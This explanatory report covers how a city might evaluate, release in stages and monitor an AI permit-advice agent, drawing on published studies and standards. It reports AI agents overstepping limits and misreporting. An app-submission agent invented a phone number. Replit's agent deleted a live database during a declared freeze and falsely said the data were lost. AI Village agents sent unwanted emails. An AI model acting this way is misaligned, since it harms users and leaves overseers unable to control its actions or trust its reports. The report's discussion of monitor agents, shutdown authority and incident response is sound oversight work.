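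The run cost about $1,000. Development and submission cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had made a decision. The researchers had set the agent to check every five minutes instead of the usual 30. Partway through, without any instruction to save money, the agent handed the checks to helper agents and shortened its memory files, which cut the cost from $35 to $3 an hour.

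The logs also contained a fault that nobody noticed during the run. Apple's form required a phone number, and the agent invented one from a range reserved for fiction. It had asked for help with the login details, so it could have asked for a number too. The researchers suspect that their warning about avoidable requests for help encouraged it to invent one instead. If a city scored a permit agent on how rarely it asked clerks for help, the agent might likewise invent the height of a deck.

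The app's sound switch does nothing, and a screenshot on its App Store page has obvious formatting errors, so Apple's approval didn't show that the app was good. The researchers told Apple about the experiment four weeks before publishing it, because spammers could use the same method to submit apps in bulk.

### What a single success cannot show

Critics can easily dismiss such a study as unscientific because it has one run, follows no standard procedure, and can't be repeated exactly, since Apple's reviewers and the internet keep changing. Kapoor and colleagues accept these limits and don't expect to overcome them fully. They argue that standard conditions are part of what makes benchmarks unlike real work, and that a real task can give early warning of an ability before it becomes common. They also published the full logs, so other researchers can check the claims about what the agent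 did.

The reply is convincing for the claim that an agent can publish an app with very little help, because one documented case establishes that. It doesn't support the claim that agents usually can, since an agent that nearly always fails will still succeed now and then. A single run of each agent also can't show which of two agents is better.

This run also didn't test how the agent would answer a serious objection from Apple's reviewers, because they raised none. The researchers may have missed other faults in the logs, which for long tasks can be far too large to read in full.

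The city could use the method before a wider release. With a volunteer's consent, staff could follow one garage conversion from the first question to the approved permit, record every time they had to help, and read the whole log. They might learn that the agent forgets the site plan after a two-week wait. A later test with many cases could measure how often that happens.

### A staged release

The city can limit the damage from undiscovered faults by giving the agent more freedom in stages. If a stage goes badly, the city returns to the previous one, fixes the cause and tests again on new cases.

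| Stage | What the agent may do | What the city measures | What stops the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Work on copies of past cases | Task success, grounding, situatedness and cost | A score below its minimum, or any dangerous advice |
| Unseen run | Read live cases, with its replies hidden from clerks and residents | Errors compared with the clerks' errors, and speed | More errors than the clerks make, or an attempt to change a live record |
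| Limited permissions | Draft replies and applications for clerks to approve | Clerks' corrections, time saved and planted mistakes that clerks miss | Any change without approval, or too many missed mistakes |
| Wider use | Advise a growing share of residents and submit what they confirm | Right permits compared with website-only residents, wrong advice followed, and complaints | Any severe harm, or worse results than the website alone |

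For the replay, staff should restore each file to its state when the resident first asked, because a clerk's later notes may contain the answer. They also have to grade the agent by the rules in force on that date. A replay can't cover everything, because the file may not contain the resident's answer if the agent asks a question that the clerk never asked, and residents who gave up may have left no file.

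The unseen run adds current questions and shows how well the clerks do. Suppose the agent and the clerks each answer the same 500 residents and disagree about 40 of them. Specialists, who don't know which answer came from whom, judge the agent right in 22 cases, the clerks right in 15, and both wrong in 3. If all the shared answers are right, the agent is right in 482 cases (96.4%) and the clerks in 475 (95.0%). The specialists should also check a sample of the shared answers, because the clerks and the agent may have misread the same rule.

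Residents never see the agent's advice at this stage, so the test can't show how they would react to it. Even with its replies hidden, an agent that can write to the live database can damage it, so the city should connect the agent to a copy or give it a read-only login.

In the third stage, clerks may get used to approving whatever the agent drafts. The city can test this by planting mistakes in some drafts and counting how many the clerks catch, with a second check so that no planted mistake reaches a resident.

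To widen use, the city could open the agent to 5% of residents, then 25%, then everyone. Choosing the first groups at random leaves similar residents without access for comparison. One named staff member should have the authority to switch the agent off, and the city should practise doing so, including handing half-finished applications over to clerks.

### Monitoring after release

A program can compare every database change with what the resident confirmed, but people still need to read some of the logs. Suppose staff read 50 random logs a week. If a fault affects 2% of conversations, they have a 64% chance of seeing it in the first week and a 98% chance within four weeks. If it affects 0.1%, the chance within four weeks is only 18%. Because random reading can easily miss rare faults, staff should also read every log in which a tool failed, the resident asked for a clerk or an automatic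 check raised an alarm. They need to keep these logs separate when they estimate the error rate, because these conversations go wrong more often than others.

Reading the logs after a run may be too late. Kapoor and colleagues recommend a second agent that watches the first and raises an alarm during the run. They mention AI Village, a project where agents pursuing open-ended goals tried to send hundreds of unwanted emails. The city would have to test the second agent for missed faults and false alarms, as it would any other model used for grading.

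An agent's performance can also drift, which means that it changes over time even if the city has changed nothing. The company that supplies the model may update it, the council may revise a rule, or residents may start asking about heat pumps. Different checks catch these changes:

- To detect a change in the agent, the city reruns the same 300 cases every week. If the agent usually gets between 290 and 294 right and one week gets 281, staff should investigate.
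- To detect a change in the rules, a clerk updates the answer key whenever the council does.
- To detect a change in the questions, staff compare this month's topics with those in the test set and write new cases for any that are missing.

Complaints can reveal harm that the logs don't show, such as a fine issued six months later. The city should link each complaint to its conversation and report complaints per thousand conversations, because the total will rise as more people use the agent. But a low rate is weak evidence of good advice, because residents may not discover a mistake for years.

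### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent not to change anything without permission. According to Lemkin's posts, the agent then deleted the live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It also told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin was able to restore it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

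NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) uses the term "control incident" for this kind of event, in which an agent takes significant action that nobody told it to take and thereby breaks the limits its operator set. The three US agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but deployers can use it too. It has ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. An incident record for the Replit case could follow them.

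| Stage | What happened at Replit | What the city would do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Lemkin's instructions forbade changes, but the agent's permissions allowed them. | Remove the agent's permission to delete records. |
| Detect | No safeguard stopped the deletion. | Stop the agent automatically if it tries to change many records. |
| Respond | The agent wrongly reported that the data were lost. | Save the logs, and have staff check the backups themselves. |
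| Recover | Lemkin restored the data, and Replit set about separating the databases. | Keep the agent switched off until staff have fixed the permissions as well as the data. |
| Report | Lemkin and Masad described the incident publicly. | Tell the affected residents, and add the case to the test set. |

The new test should check whether the agent reports accurately as well as whether it obeys a freeze. The tester could tell the permit agent that the records are frozen, show it a fault that a quick change would seem to fix, and see whether it tries to make the change. In another version, the tester could damage a copy of the database and check whether the agent correctly reports that a backup exists. The city should also record near misses, such as a deletion that the database refused, because they show what the agent would have done with wider permissions.

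### How companies evaluate their agents

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 agents in live or pilot use. Of the 31 people who answered a question about evaluation methods, 74% had people check the agent's output, 52% used a model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. Many used more than one method. Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed had no set of test cases with expected answers, and relied on users' reactions, monitoring or comparisons between versions in live use.

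These teams mostly managed risk by limiting what their agents could do. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Some teams gave their agents read-only access or kept them in a closed environment until automatic checks had passed. Others released them to employees first, since mistakes do less damage inside the company and an expert is usually nearby. Every team that used a model as a judge also had people review some of its work. Two of these teams sent experts all the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the rest.

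The figures date from 2025 and come partly from the researchers' own contacts, so they don't show how common each practice is now. But they do show that real feedback can arrive late, a difficulty that better models won't remove. For example, an agent that prepares insurance requests may get its real feedback weeks later, when the insurer refuses to pay.

Lu and colleagues found similar gaps in a survey of 27 companies with AI products. In 63% of them, staff had little confidence that a model update would improve the product, and about a quarter had no explicit criteria for judging it. Some teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues kept old models running because new ones broke their agents. The city should replay its past cases before it accepts an update, even if the new model has better benchmark scores.

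### Separate thresholds

The city should set a minimum score for each property before it sees the results, and deploy the agent only if it meets all of them. An average could hide a low score, since an agent that scored 100% for task success, 99% for grounding and 80% for situatedness would still average 93%.

Severe harm needs its own strict limit. The city has to choose a maximum rate, such as one wrongly changed file per thousand applications, and show that the true rate is probably lower. The maximum can't be zero in practice, because no number of tests can prove that an event will never happen.

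How good the agent itself must be depends on who checks its work:

rate of harm = rate at which the agent makes the mistake × share of those mistakes that reviewers miss

If clerks catch 80% of wrongly addressed changes, the agent can make up to five per thousand and still stay within the limit of one per thousand taking effect. If nobody checks, the agent can make at most one per thousand. The same test results may therefore justify letting an agent draft applications but not submit them.

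### The permit agent's result sheet

Suppose the city has fixed the faults it found earlier and tested a new version of the permit agent. A one-page sheet for the people deciding whether to deploy it could begin with the scope.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Permit agent 14, with its model, harness and instructions unchanged throughout the tests |
| Proposed use | Residents read its advice directly and confirm applications, which it then submits |
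| Tested on | Recent questions in English about detached houses |
| Not tested on | Flats, other languages and photographs |

The results follow, with 95% confidence bounds. As before, the figures are invented.

| Requirement | Threshold | Result | Allowing for chance | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The database has the confirmed application and no other change | At least 98% | 597 of 600 | At least 98.7% | Yes |
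| Statements match their sources | At least 99% | 2,985 of 3,000 | At least 99.1% | Yes |
| Reported submissions are in the database | None missing in the test | 600 of 600 | Up to 0.5% missing | Yes |
| The agent finds and uses the deciding facts | At least 95% | 292 of 300 | At least 95.2% | Yes |
| Residents choose the right permits more often than with the website alone | A clear gain | 76% against 70%, with 1,250 residents in each group | A gain of 2.5 to 9.5 points | Yes |
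| Residents reject wrong advice or ask a clerk | More than half | 24 of 60 | At least 29% | No |
| The agent changes another resident's file, with nobody checking | Under 1 in 1,000 | 0 of 600 | Up to 5 in 1,000 | Not shown |
| The same mistake takes effect after a clerk's check | Under 1 in 1,000 | Clerks caught 88 of 100 planted mistakes | Up to 0.9 in 1,000 | Yes |

The city shouldn't approve the proposed use. Residents followed most of the wrong advice, and 600 clean runs are too few to show that the agent can safely submit applications on its own. But the results support a narrower use, in which clerks check every reply and approve every change. The sheet would end with that decision, the name of the person responsible and a date for the next review.

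That use would also produce some of the missing evidence. To show that the agent on its own changes the wrong file in fewer than one case in a thousand, the city needs about 2,400 more runs without that error. Collecting them would take three months if clerks use the agent for 800 applications a month and record every mistake they catch. If the developers change the agent in the meantime, the count starts again. More runs won't solve the problem with wrong advice, so the city would have to change how the agent presents its answers, perhaps by adding a link to the rule, and repeat the trial with residents.

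### Official standards in late 2026

Official US guidance is still largely drafts and voluntary practices. The most relevant draft on benchmarks is AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* set a March 31, 2026 deadline for comments on it.

In February 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) describes the initiative's focus as security, identity and whether agents from different suppliers can work together. The law firm Pillsbury also lists testing, evaluation and assurance among the initiative's areas, and expects that later guidance could influence what buyers demand of suppliers.

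The center's name seems to have changed since then. The federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, and NIST's recent documents come from a Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On November 24, 2026, the center published a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), on measuring uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than without it. The draft is open for comment until February 22. It may matter more to the city than the draft on benchmarks, because trials of advice also measure how much AI helps people.

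NIST also started a testing programme called the AI Technology Evaluation in July 2026. It uses data that the models haven't seen, which should reduce the problem of leaked answers. But according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, it will start with models that interpret images and text, so buyers won't yet learn much about agents from it.

NIST works with other countries' institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose ten members include the European Union, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. In July 2026, the network published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for independent evaluators. The guide leaves out agent evaluations, uplift studies and open-world evaluations. For agents, it refers readers to METR's protocol, NIST's AI 800-2, the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues,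 and the checklist by Zhu and colleagues.

In the joint test by Singapore and Korea, the two institutes got different results for the same model. This helps show why a standard would have to specify the tools and simulated users as well as the tasks and grading criteria, since testers could otherwise choose different ones. For now, the city would have to write its own requirements into its contract with the supplier, including access to full logs, notice of every model update and the right to repeat the tests.
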